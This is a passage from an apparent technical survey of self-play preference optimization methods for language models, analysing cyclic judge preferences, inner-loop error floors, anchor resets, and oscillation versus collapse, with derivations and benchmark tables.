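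A cycle in the judge's verdicts is not evidence of a cycle in people's preferences. Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the judge's rankings by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the repaired rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings. They conclude that the cycles are mostly sparse noise. The test is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because there were so few cycles to repair.

If judges' cycles occur mainly among responses of similar quality, the harm to users may be limited. Suppose that, between any two of three responses, people prefer either one with probability at most 0.55, but the judge reports a cycle of certain wins. Training may cycle among the three forever, but people would prefer one mixture of them to another at most 55 percent of the time. The bound in terms of δ would allow much larger losses. A cycle also matters for convergence only if no other response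 beats every response in it, because otherwise the policy learns to avoid them all.

Changing the judge's prompt helps only a little. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly reduced cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare responses separately on each item of a prompt-specific checklist, which reduced cycles but did not eliminate them.

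It also changed the game, which now has one preference matrix per criterion, and a policy should do well on all of them. If the opponent can choose the criterion, von Neumann's minimax theorem no longer applies and the outcome depends on who moves first, so the usual self-play proofs fail. *Back to Blackwell* instead penalizes the opponent for departing from the reference policy, which gives the opponent's best response in closed form. It trains a single policy against the criterion on which that policy is currently weakest.

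### A judge that separates rank from cycle

Many training runs avoid cyclic preferences by using a Bradley-Terry judge, whose scores put all responses in a single order. Every prompt then has a best response, so stable training with such a judge is not evidence that training converges when preferences are cyclic.

PairRM can represent cycles because it reads both responses together, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The General Preference Model (GPM) is cheaper. It maps each response to a vector v(y) and computes the log-odds from pairs of vectors. Huang and colleagues combine this with a score in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC):

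log-odds of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

The matrix W is antisymmetric, so the last term changes sign when y and y′ swap places. In two dimensions, if the responses' vectors have length 1, that term is the sine of the angle between them. Three responses with equal scores and vectors 120 degrees apart form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a win probability of 0.70. Since a sine never exceeds 1, a fourth response whose score is more than 1 higher beats all three. The trained model also scales the cyclic term separately for each prompt.

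A four-dimensional GPM can represent this combination, but a two-dimensional one cannot, because the cycle's vectors must surround the origin, while a response that beats them all needs them on one side of a line through the origin. Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed dimension, GPM cannot represent some cycles together with a dominant response. But their proof fixes where the cycle's vectors lie, and their own four-dimensional construction represents the same pattern of wins with a dominant response by placing the vectors differently. HRC's advantage is therefore that it makes the combination easier to learn, which fits their synthetic tests, where HRC found the dominant response faster than GPM.

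The separation is also incomplete in practice. The vectors must average to zero, or part of the cyclic term acts as another score. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1.

Huang and colleagues train with DSPPO, a version of SPPO whose judge changes every round. In round t, DSPPO multiplies the judge's score part by 1 + 1/√t and its cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. They prove that the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/√T if the judge's errors shrink fast enough on average. An error of ε in the log-odds changes a probability by at most ε/4, so a judge with a permanent error of ε would leave up to ε/2 in the gap, in line with the 2δ above. But in their application the "true" preferences are those of the final HRC judge, so the theorem does not cover the difference between HRC and people. It also gives no guarantee for the last policy.

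They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three rounds with judges built on either Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the result after round 3 with the Gemma judge, then with the Llama judge:

| Judge and method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08% / 40.56% | 40.9% / 43.7% | 8.08 / 7.99 |
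| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% / 41.14% | 42.1% / 41.2% | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% / 40.62% | 43.6% / 44.6% | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% / 41.90% | 46.8% / 44.7% | 8.24 / 7.86 |

With the Gemma judge, the full method beat Bradley-Terry by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval. With the Llama judge, it led by 1.3 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.7 points for a single win rate on the benchmark's 805 prompts. HRC with ordinary SPPO had a raw win rate 2.3 points above Bradley-Terry's with the Llama judge, but its responses were longer, and controlling for length removed the difference. The Llama judge was more accurate than the Gemma judge, scoring 71 percent against 57 percent on RewardBench 2, a test of picking the best of four responses. Yet the best policy on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard was trained with the Gemma judge.

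Handling cycles probably does not explain the gains. DSPPO's schedule gives the cyclic part a weight of zero in round 1, 0.29 in round 2 and 0.42 in round 3, while the weight on the score part never falls below 1.58. The most successful runs therefore trained mainly on scores. The benchmarks also would not reveal a cycle, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with one fixed model and MT-Bench grades responses individually. Detecting a cycle would require comparing the checkpoints with each other, and human raters would have to judge those comparisons to show whether people's preferences contain the same cycle.

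## What if each round's inner problem is only partly solved?

When each response has its own logit, the next policy can be computed from a closed-form expression. With a language model, the trainer has to find weights that reproduce that policy, usually by gradient descent on a loss. This search is each round's inner problem, and the theorems assume that the next policy is its exact solution.

The nested methods pose the problem in different ways:

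- SPPO minimizes the average of [log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) − η(Aπₜ)(y)]² over responses y drawn from πₜ.
- INPO maximizes η times the margin against πₜ, minus the KL divergence from a geometric mixture of πₜ and π_ref, with weight ηβ on π_ref.
- MPO maximizes the margin minus two penalties, β KL(π, π_ref) and KL(π, πₜ)/η.
- COMAL nests twice. Each INPO round contains a minimization, and a whole series of rounds has to solve the penalized game before the reference moves.

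In practice, training stops after a fixed number of gradient steps or one pass over the round's responses. Zhou and colleagues say that a small number of inner steps is typical and that the theory usually ignores the resulting error. That error may not be small, because a single round can require a large change in the policy. At η = 133, the smallest step size in the INPO runs of Nan and colleagues, if one response's margin is 0.1 higher than another's, its log-odds against the other should rise by 13 nats in one round, which multiplies the odds by about 600,000. More gradient steps would not fully remove the error, because the loss covers only the few responses sampled for each prompt.

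### How leftover error adds up

Let eₜ be the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium before round t. Suppose an exact round would shrink it to (1 − c)eₜ and the unfinished solution adds at most ε:

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − c) eₜ + ε.

Applying this T times gives

e_T ≤ (1 − c)ᵀ e₀ + ε [1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …] ≤ (1 − c)ᵀ e₀ + ε/c.

The first term vanishes and an error floor of ε/c remains, so a slow contraction magnifies the error of each round. The floor is higher in weakly penalized games, where c is small. Under MPO's theorem with a fixed reference and the largest step size it allows, the floor is 26ε at β = 0.1 and 2,500ε at β = 0.01. EGPO's bound, with the sharper step-size condition from the tabular analysis, gives 31ε and 301ε for the same values of β.

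If the solver's log-probability for each response is within ε of the exact value, the error adds at most ε to the KL distance. Under MPO's bound, a floor of 0.1 nats then requires log-probabilities accurate to within 0.004 at β = 0.1 and 0.00004 at β = 0.01. Each log-probability covers a whole response, so its error is the sum of the errors on its tokens.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for their proximal outer loop, which adds a second penalty of weight β′ toward the previous policy π_k. For a candidate next policy π, define

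r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β′ log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − (Aπ)(y).

An exact solution makes r(y) the same for every response. For an approximate one, let √ε be half the difference between the largest and smallest values of r. (With many prompts, ε is the average of this squared quantity.) If every outer step achieves ε or better, then

KL(π_β, π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2β′))⁻ᵏ KL(π_β, π₀) + 2ε/β².

The remaining error is again a per-step error divided by a contraction rate. We subtract the equilibrium equation from the definition of r, multiply by π − π_β and sum over responses. The antisymmetric part cancels, as in the EGPO proof, and r contributes at most √ε times the L1 distance between π and π_β. Applying Pinsker's inequality turns this into an added error of ε/(ββ′) per step and halves the contraction rate. Dividing by the remaining rate, β/(2β′), gives 2ε/β². The strength of the second penalty, β′,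 cancels because a larger β′ slows the outer loop but also reduces the error r adds at each step.

If β = 0.1, β′ = 1, and the values of r end up within 0.02 of each other, then ε = 0.0001 and the residue is 0.02 nats. Starting from the largest possible distance of 5 nats, the first term takes about 113 outer steps to fall to 0.02 nats. With β = 0.01 and the same spread in r, the residue is 2 nats. Reducing it to 0.02 nats requires a spread of 0.002.

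### An unfinished round can be harmless

Both bounds allow the solver to make the same error in every round, even at the equilibrium. But gradient descent that starts from the current policy makes no error at the equilibrium, because that policy is already the round's exact solution.

Suppose the inner loop always covers the same fraction f of the distance to the INPO target, for every logit. The new logits are then

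θₜ + f · [ηβ(θ_ref − θₜ) + η Aπₜ],

which is an exact INPO round with step size fη. Stopping early costs speed and leaves no floor at all. The claim that inner errors accumulate is therefore a worst case, and it fits noise or a systematic bias better than it fits a short inner loop.

The trouble starts when the fractions differ. In SPPO, the gradient on a separate logit is proportional to the response's probability, so rare responses lag behind common ones. Shared weights create other imbalances. The two-weight network from the section on neural policies, with logits (θ, φ, −θ), shows how much this can matter. (The calculation is not from the literature.) Let each INPO round fit its target by least squares over uniformly drawn pairs, with β = 0.02 and η = 0.14 as before. Choose the inner learning rate so that each gradient step removes 20 percent of the remaining error in θ but only 7 percent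 of the error in φ. Near the equilibrium, the squared distance then changes as follows:

| Inner gradient steps per round | Average change per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.08% |
| 10 | +0.10% |
| 20 | −0.17% |
| exact solution | −0.51% |

In this example, self-play converges with twenty steps on each round's inner problem but not with ten. It also converges when the inner problem is solved exactly, because this network can represent any policy with full support, so the minimizer is the tabular update.

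This complicates the case for single-step methods. Zhou and colleagues present their IPO loss as the more faithful implementation, but one gradient step on it matches the theoretical update only with separate logits. With shared weights, JJᵀ distorts the step. A nested method that fully solves each inner problem avoids this distortion, provided the network can represent the target. A nested method that stops early needs several gradient steps per round and still keeps some of the distortion.

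### A test on constructed games

The main experimental evidence against nested methods is that SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed in the matrix games of Chen and colleagues. ONPO is an optimistic method that solves two inner problems per round. The inner loop ran for up to ten gradient steps, stopping early if the loss changed by 10⁻⁵ or less between steps. For each algorithm, Chen and colleagues searched over step sizes on 100 sampled games and kept the setting that converged most often. The nested methods failed with both tabular and neural policies, and they took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the single-step methods.

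Chen and colleagues suggest that ten inner steps might be too few, but they did not try more because the running time was already too long. Their search grid may also have contributed, because it capped inner learning rates at 0.1. For a uniform tabular policy over ten responses, ten steps at that rate cover only about 18 percent of the distance to SPPO's target. The single-step methods could use rates up to 100, and the rates selected for OMWU were 9 for tabular policies and 100, the maximum, for neural ones. Raising the inner learning rate might have helped as much as adding steps.

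MPO has a separate problem, which more inner steps would not fix. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the opponent is the current policy. Their implementation freezes the opponent together with the reference and replaces both after a set number of iterations, and Chen and colleagues copied this form. Between replacements, the policy then approaches

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((Aπ_ref)(y)/β),

which is a multiplicative-weights step of size 1/β. Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2 and β = 0.1, an exact solution against the current policy divides the KL distance by 9.3. An exact solution against the frozen one multiplies it by 9.3.

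Chen and colleagues used β = 0.001 and replaced the reference every 1,000 rounds. With these settings, solving the inner problems exactly would be equivalent to taking multiplicative-weights steps of size up to about 630, which is large enough to put nearly all probability on the best response to the previous reference. MPO's failure in these games is therefore weak evidence about the effect of inner error. SPPO's failure is better evidence, because Chen and colleagues plotted its average policy, which approaches equilibrium when the updates are exact and the steps are small.

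Single-step methods do not always need less compute in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their own language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take around a thousand GPU-hours. The available EGPO code repeatedly unloads and reloads the optimizer, and Nash-MD has to sample from a mixture of two models.

### EGPO's language-model experiment

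Zhou and colleagues tested the single-step idea on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They fine-tuned one copy as a classifier on a mixture of public preference datasets and treated its outputs as the true preferences. Another copy, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset, served as both the reference policy and the starting point. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. For every method, they trained low-rank adapters for 10 epochs with β = 0.1, the same learning rate and responses of at most 64 tokens.

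EGPO approximated uniformly drawn pairs as described earlier, by sampling at temperature 2 from the top ten tokens. The experiment also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its steps do not match the plain gradient steps in the derivation.

For evaluation, each checkpoint generated ten responses to each of 100 test prompts, and the same classifier compared them. For each method, Zhou and colleagues kept the two checkpoints that did best against the reference, and they compared these checkpoints in pairs. Each table cell below averages the row method's win rates over those checkpoints.

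| | Reference | MPO | Nash-MD | INPO update | Online IPO | Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.2% | 52.2% | 54.7% | 57.2% | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| MPO | 71.1% | | 52.2% | 53.7% | 58.1% | 68.0% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | | | 52.7% | 61.1% | 70.7% |
| INPO update | 72.3% | | | | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| Online IPO | 66.6% | | | | | 61.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | | | | | |

Here "INPO update" means that update taken as a single gradient step on the IPO loss, and Nash-MD is written the same way. Nash-MD-PG is the policy-gradient version that Munos and colleagues proposed for language models.

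EGPO came first in every comparison. Zhou and colleagues read the gap between the two versions of Nash-MD, 73 percent against 55, as an advantage over nested optimization. But Nash-MD-PG also takes one gradient step per update, so the comparison is between two single-step approximations and says little about unfinished inner loops. The two runs differ in several other ways:

- Nash-MD sampled its response pairs at temperature 2 from the top ten tokens, and Nash-MD-PG sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary.
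- The IPO loss compares two responses, which cancels any constant in their payoffs. The policy-gradient formula that Zhou and colleagues give uses one response and subtracts no baseline, which makes the gradient noisier.
- Nash-MD-PG ran on the trainer from the TRL software library, after Zhou and colleagues had corrected an error in how it sampled with adapters. The single-step methods ran on trainers they wrote themselves.
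- One learning rate for all methods may suit one loss better than another.

Online IPO helps separate these. It samples like Nash-MD-PG, at temperature 1 and from the full vocabulary, and its gradient is a policy gradient, as Tiapkin and colleagues showed. Yet it wins 67 percent of the time against the reference. So 11 of the 18 points separate two policy-gradient methods, and the likely causes of that gap are noise, the opponent and the software. Another 6 points separate Online IPO from the INPO update, which differs mainly in how the trainer draws the pairs. Nash-MD's mixed opponent adds less than a point.

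MPO's result is harder to reconcile with the matrix test. MPO takes several gradient steps per iteration, uses the frozen opponent described above and fails on the constructed games, but in this run it wins 47.9 percent of its comparisons with EGPO. A single win rate over 1,000 independent yes-or-no verdicts would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. MPO also beats the single-step versions of Nash-MD and INPO. Evidently, a method doesn't have to solve the inner problem completely to do well in a run like this.

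The two tests measure different things. The matrix games have equilibria that mix many responses, and Chen and colleagues tracked the gap down to 10⁻⁶. The language model starts from a weak reference, so it can gain a lot by moving toward responses the classifier prefers, and the run may end before any spiral develops. The results also show no cycle between methods, since the six methods and the reference form one consistent order in the table above. Zhou and colleagues call the preferences non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does worse than Nash-MD against the reference. That pattern rules out a single score per model, but it is compatible with a consistent order.

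### Slow targets and anchor resets

The practical algorithms follow a schedule for moving the policy that anchors the penalty. Nash Prox moves it a little at every step. It keeps a second set of weights, called a target network, and updates it by

θ_target ← (1 − κ) θ_target + κ θ.

Deep reinforcement learning has long used this device to keep a training target from moving too fast. A constant κ corresponds to roughly 1/κ gradient steps per proximal problem. Tiapkin and colleagues found it better to let κ shrink as 1/(ct + 1), which lengthens the inner problems as training goes on. Setting c = 1 would make the target close to the plain average of all past weights. They use c = 0.3, which favours recent weights enough that the weighted average age is about 23 percent of the run so far.

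In the language-model run with Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox beat Online IPO in 56 percent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The two methods differ mainly in their target, so the extra penalty probably helped. The run cannot show whether it helped by approximating the proximal method better or simply by penalizing movement more.

MPO and COMAL move the anchor in jumps. Wang and colleagues show that, when the current policy is the opponent, a phase of N iterations between jumps reduces the KL distance to that phase's equilibrium to at most (1 + ηβ)⁻ᴺ times its initial value. They note that N must be sufficiently large but give no figure.

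Resetting the anchor too early can undo the stabilization. If the anchor is reset every round, the penalty pulls the policy toward where it already is, and the update reduces to multiplicative weights. In rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2, β = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the INPO update near the centre still moves outward when the anchor is reset every 8 rounds, but moves inward when resets are 9 or more rounds apart. With 25 rounds between resets, each phase cuts the KL distance to 31 percent of its previous value, compared with 11 percent when the inner problem is solved exactly.

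In the EGPO experiment, MPO's win rate against the reference stayed between 57 and 59 percent for six epochs and then jumped to 72 percent. A reset in the seventh epoch would explain the jump, though Zhou and colleagues do not report when resets occurred.

Wang and colleagues also found that MPO did clearly worse when they kept the anchor fixed for the whole run instead of resetting it. They used a separate model to score the harmfulness of answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with lower scores for safer answers. The starting model scored 6.4, and the model scored −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after successive rounds of self-play. A run without self-play on the same number of prompts reached −4.2, about the level of the first round. This fits the frozen-opponent formula, which predicts that training without a reset approaches one fixed response to the starting model and then has little left to gain. Repeated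 resets move the policy further in the direction the judge prefers. For safety, this is probably what the developer wants, since a harmless answer should beat a harmful one whoever the opponent is, which also makes the policy unlikely to cycle.

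## When do repeated preference updates oscillate, and when do they collapse?

Resetting the anchor makes the reference follow the policy in jumps. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a model in which it follows by a fixed fraction every round. The model has three settings:

- **α** is how far the reference follows the current policy. Each round's reference is proportional to πₜ^α · π_ref^(1−α), so it never moves at α = 0 and equals the current policy at α = 1.
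- **λ** is the share of on-policy sampling. The trainer draws the responses it compares from μₜ = λπₜ + (1 − λ)π₀, where π₀ is a fixed source such as an earlier model.
- **β** is the weight of the KL penalty toward the round's reference, so a small β means a strong update. Chen, He and colleagues use the letter for the inverse, so their β is 1/β here.

Every round minimizes the IPO loss exactly, with a separate logit for each response and exact preference probabilities. The next policy is then

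πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp((Aμₜ)(y)/β).

With λ = 1, this is the INPO update with step size 1/β. If it converges, it reaches the regularized equilibrium for a penalty of (1 − α)β. Raising α therefore gives the previous policy more weight in each update and also weakens the penalty that defines the equilibrium.

### When the uniform policy becomes unstable

Take rock-paper-scissors with margin a, and let π_ref and π₀ both be uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point. To find out whether it attracts nearby policies, shift the logits by a small vector x whose entries sum to zero. The probabilities move by x/3. The off-policy samples contribute nothing, because every response has margin zero against the uniform policy. One round turns x into

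x′ = αx + (λ/3β) Ax.

Applying A twice to such a vector multiplies it by −3a², so the eigenvalues of A on these vectors are ±i√3a. Those of the whole update are α ± iλa/(√3β). Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance from the uniform policy by

α² + λ²a²/(3β²),

and the policy moves away when this exceeds 1. In the notation of Chen, He and colleagues, the condition is α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

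For a = 0.3, λ = 1 and α = 0, the fixed point is unstable once their β exceeds √3/0.3, or about 5.8, which corresponds to a KL weight below about 0.17. At a KL weight of 0.05, a policy that starts with 34 percent rock, 33 percent paper and 33 percent scissors answers paper more than 99 percent of the time after five rounds. From then on, it switches every round to the response that beats its previous favourite.

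When α = 1, the factor is 1 + λ²a²/(3β²), which exceeds 1 for every β and every positive λ. This is the outward drift of multiplicative weights with step size λ/β.

The proof covers only policies near the centre, but for α below 1 the conclusion holds more widely. The fixed points of this example are regularized equilibria, and Munos and colleagues proved that there is only one, which here is the uniform policy. A policy repelled from it therefore has no other fixed point to converge to.

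Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits Bradley-Terry log-odds to the comparisons, is less stable than IPO in the same model. Near a probability of 1/2, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, so the critical β is four times as large, rising from 0.17 to 0.69 in the example above. At β = 0.1 and α = 0, a cycle in which each response beats the next 55 percent of the time is enough to destabilize on-policy DPO, while IPO remains stable up to about 67 percent.

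### Settings that guarantee convergence

Chen, He and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, for any preference matrix, if

α + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The softmax function at most halves distances between logit vectors, so under this condition every round brings any two policies closer together.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It adds the two parts of the update as if they pointed the same way, but in rock-paper-scissors they are at right angles. The β needed to satisfy it also grows with the number of responses n, because the general bound on ‖A‖ is (n − 1)/2. With α = 0.5, λ = 1 and a million responses, that bound gives a β of about 500,000.

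For α strictly between 0 and 1, the method behind the fixed-reference theorem of Wang and colleagues avoids this dependence. The extension to λ below 1 is not in either paper, but it is short. Let π* be the fixed point and m the largest margin in A. The steps of the EGPO proof, with πₜ₊₁ − π* as the multiplier, then give

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ α KL(π*, πₜ) − (1 − α) KL(πₜ₊₁, π*) − α KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) + (λm/β) · ‖πₜ₊₁ − π*‖₁ · ‖πₜ₊₁ − πₜ‖₁.

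By Pinsker's inequality, the negative terms outweigh the last one whenever λm/β ≤ √(α(1 − α)). The KL distance then shrinks by at least a factor of α every round. With α = 0.5, λ = 1 and margins up to 1/2, β ≥ 1 is enough for any number of responses.

The table compares these results for rock-paper-scissors with a = 0.3 and λ = 1. The last column gives the length of one full turn around the centre at the critical β.

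| α | Centre unstable for β below | Chen, He and colleagues guarantee convergence above | KL argument guarantees it from | Rounds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | no guarantee | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 26 | 3.0 | 44 |
| 1 | any value | no guarantee | no guarantee | varies |

Based on results like these, Chen, He and colleagues advise developers to keep α small. This is right if β is fixed, but changing α then also changes the target. If the developer instead wants the equilibrium for a particular penalty, say (1 − α)β = 0.1, and adjusts β to match, then with a = 0.3 the uniform policy is stable only when α is above 0.5. For a fixed target, a reference that follows the policy closely and a large β together produce the small steps that a weak penalty requires.

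Their other advice is to mix in off-policy data. Halving λ halves the critical β, but it can also move the fixed point, depending on π₀. Suppose π₀ answers rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with a = 0.3, a uniform reference and (1 − α)β = 0.1. Fully on-policy training has the uniform policy as its fixed point, with a duality gap of zero. At λ = 0.5, the fixed point answers paper about 45 percent of the time, because paper beats π₀'s most frequent answer, and the duality gap is 0.11.

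Fixed sampling has a related weakness even in a single round. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats all the others but IPO ranks it below another. For example, IPO can rank a response that narrowly wins every comparison below one that loses to it but beats the rest by wide margins.

### When one response takes over

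Without cycles, the same settings can produce the opposite behaviour. Chen, He and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, among any three, the highest beats the lowest at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the lowest. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so changing the policy cannot reverse the direction of training.

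Two responses are enough to see the effect. Suppose that people prefer the first 60 percent of the time, so its margin is 0.1. Whatever the sampling distribution, its payoff exceeds the other's by 0.1, and its log-odds follow

rₜ₊₁ = αrₜ + (1 − α)r_ref + 0.1/β.

For α below 1 they converge to r_ref + 0.1/((1 − α)β). With a uniform reference and β = 0.2, the policy ends up giving the preferred response with these probabilities:

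| α | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 99.3% |
| 1 | approaches 100% |

At α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, on-policy training leads the policy to almost always give an answer that is preferred 60 percent of the time. With the same settings, training on rock-paper-scissors with a = 0.3 oscillates forever.

The collapse theorem of Chen, He and colleagues extends this to any number of responses, under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. For α = 1 and some off-policy sampling, it proves that the policy converges to the best response and that its entropy eventually falls every round. For α and λ below 1, it states that the best response eventually has probability at least

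1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2(1 − α)β)) − 1).

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest average advantage, against π₀, that any response has over the next one in the order. The exponent is therefore proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is zero when sampling is either fully on-policy or fully off-policy. In the two-response example with α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the bound is negative, although the true probability is 99.3 percent. So the theorem can't support the paper's conclusion that more on-policy sampling leads to more collapse.

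A one-round result in the same paper is better evidence, showing that, under some conditions on the preferences, sampling more from the better responses widens the gaps between them. The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the mechanism. Suppose that, of ten responses, one has a Bradley-Terry score of 2, one has a score of 1, and the other eight each have a score of −3, with a uniform reference policy and (1 − α)β = 0.1. The first two responses both beat the weak ones almost every time, so comparisons with weak responses barely separate them. Uniform sampling gives a policy that favours the first over the second by about 1.7 to 1. On-policy sampling mostly compares the two strong responses with each other, and the ratio settles at about 9 to 1.

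Chen, He and colleagues also claim that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This is wrong for α below 1, because each round adds back a share 1 − α of the reference, so r_ref enters the final log-odds in full. Their proof includes this term, but the theorem statement omits it. The stated bound holds for a uniform reference but can fail for one that strongly favours worse responses. Language models often have such a reference, since a good long answer may be extremely unlikely under it.

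Whether collapse is a failure depends on the goal. When one response beats all the others, a policy that collapses onto it has reached the equilibrium of the original game. But the policy also loses diversity. In the two-response example, 40 percent of people prefer the response it no longer gives.

A flat training curve may mean that the policy has reached a balanced mixture or that it gives one response every time. Entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses, distinguishes these cases. It is log 3, or about 1.1, at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and close to zero after a collapse.

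### Simulations on HelpSteer

Chen, He and colleagues ran the update on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 responses that people scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They chose four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to σ(s − s′), where s and s′ are the two responses' scores on that attribute.

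This produced 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The remaining 2,455 were neither and were excluded. Every run lasted 3,000 iterations and used the uniform policy as both π_ref and the starting policy π₀.

For cyclic matrices, the responses' probabilities varied more over time as either α or λ/β increased. This variation, measured after a burn-in period and averaged over the four responses, differed widely between matrices at the stronger settings. For strongly transitive matrices, the entropy of the final policy fell sharply toward zero as either setting increased. Both trends agree with the theory.

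One of the paper's illustrative runs conflicts with the KL argument. In that run, the policy is described as oscillating without converging on a cyclic matrix at α = 0.9 and λ/β = 0.4. Since no margin exceeds 1/2, λm/β is at most 0.2, below the KL argument's limit of 0.3. The KL distance to the fixed point must then shrink by at least 10 percent a round, whatever the matrix. Over the 100 iterations plotted, it falls by a factor of more than 30,000, so any oscillation at these settings is temporary. The paper's other oscillating example, with α = 0.45 and λ/β = 8, is more plausible, because a three-response cycle with the same margins as the one in that matrix, about 0.23, would be unstable at those settings.

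All 118 cycles depend on how the matrices were built, with the deciding attribute chosen at random for each pair of answers. If one attribute decided every comparison for a prompt, the preferences would follow Bradley-Terry exactly and could never form a cycle. A matrix with randomly chosen attributes might describe someone who judges the first two answers by correctness and the next two by verbosity, but it doesn't describe a group of raters who each care about one attribute. For such a group, each probability would be an average over the attributes, which could still produce cycles but would smooth out many of the conflicts. Even with the random choice, only 1.6 percent of prompts produced a cycle. The paper's claim that oscillation "arises broadly" in matrices from real human feedback is stronger than this evidence supports.

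The main experiments also fix λ at 0.5 and vary only β, on the grounds that the two appear in the update as a ratio. This is true of the on-policy term, but the off-policy term has weight (1 − λ)/β. The aggregated results therefore don't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, although a few runs on single matrices vary λ.

To study noise, Chen, He and colleagues replaced each probability with the result of five simulated comparisons, and they still observed convergence, collapse and oscillation. But they drew the comparisons once and kept them for the whole run, which changes the game rather than adding fresh noise to each update. This can create cycles that were not in the original preferences.

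None of the paper's experiments involved training a network. The simulations apply the exact formula to four probabilities. This tests the algebra on varied matrices but leaves out shared weights, incomplete updates and the new sampling noise in each round.

### Last and average policies in small games

Two of the papers that prove the last-iterate theorems also plot how policies move in small games. Wang and colleagues show that the last iterate of mirror descent cycles around the equilibrium, but converges when a penalty is added for moving away from a reference policy. A larger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the endpoint further from the original equilibrium. They also report poor last-iterate convergence for standard deep reinforcement learning methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker.

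In their work on OMWU, Chen and colleagues compare the last policy with the average policy for the INPO update on games with ten responses. They report a stark contrast in the duality gap and cite it as a reason to prefer algorithms with last-iterate guarantees. But the INPO update has last-iterate guarantees when its steps are small enough, so the contrast may come from the step size. If the learning rate they list is the optimizer's, as their formulas suggest, the step size was 0.4 with a penalty of 0.001. COMAL's theorem for this update requires a step size of at most 0.002. In the model above, those settings correspond to α = 0.9996, β = 2.5 and λ = 1, at which a rock-paper-scissors cycle with margins above about 0.12 repels the policy. The largest margin in their games was 1/2.

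Another of their plots shows OMWU's burn-in in rock-paper-scissors with a = 1/2, starting near a corner. The per-round drop in the adjusted KL distance oscillates at first and later declines steadily.

A curve can also be flat during the burn-in, because a better response can still be too rare to affect it. Suppose the policy almost always answers rock, and paper has probability e⁻¹⁰. With a step size of 1/2, the log-probability of paper grows by about 1/4 per round, so paper needs about 40 rounds to become common.

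During those rounds the policy hardly changes and its entropy is close to zero, just as after a collapse. The duality gap distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 for a policy that always gives a response that no other response beats, and 1 for a policy that always answers rock in this game.

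## What do language-model runs of a few rounds show?

The HelpSteer simulations ran for 3,000 rounds, but most language-model runs stop after three. The table uses a common notation, with step size η and KL weight β, to list the settings that Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, Zhang and colleagues for INPO, Wang and colleagues for MPO, and Liu and colleagues for COMAL.

| Run | Year | Starting model | Judge | Rounds | η | β |
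|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| INPO | 2024 | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | reward model or pairwise model | 3 | 200 | 0.0017 |
| MPO | 2024 | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | pairwise model | 3 | 1, falling toward 0 | 0.2 |
| MPO | 2024 | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | pairwise model | 4 | 1, falling toward 0 | 0.3 |
| INPO, rerun | 2026 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | reward model | 3 | 133 to 1,067 | 0.0025 or less |
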